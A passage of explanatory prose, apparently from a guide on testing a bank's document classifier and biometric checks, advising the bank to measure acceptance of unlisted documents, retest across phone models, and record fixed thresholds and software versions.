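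The sample has no target for unlisted documents that receive a listed label. In the RVL-CDIP experiments, even a well-trained classifier accepted nearly half of such documents. If the bank wrote "fewer than 5%" without measuring the rate, it probably could not meet that target. It would do better to record that the target is missing and measure the rate.

Phone models are among the triggers because the camera can change the result. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that error rates varied significantly between smartphones in an earlier round of government tests of software that checks for a live person. Phones may not affect document photographs in the same way, but the bank can find out by photographing the same documents with each common phone.

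Changing the threshold also requires a retest. The FIDO Alliance keeps the threshold fixed throughout a test, and a vendor that wants certificates for two settings must submit two products. The bank should likewise write the threshold and the software versions into its envelope. If staff loosen the threshold during a busy month to reduce complaints, the error rates measured at the old setting no longer apply.
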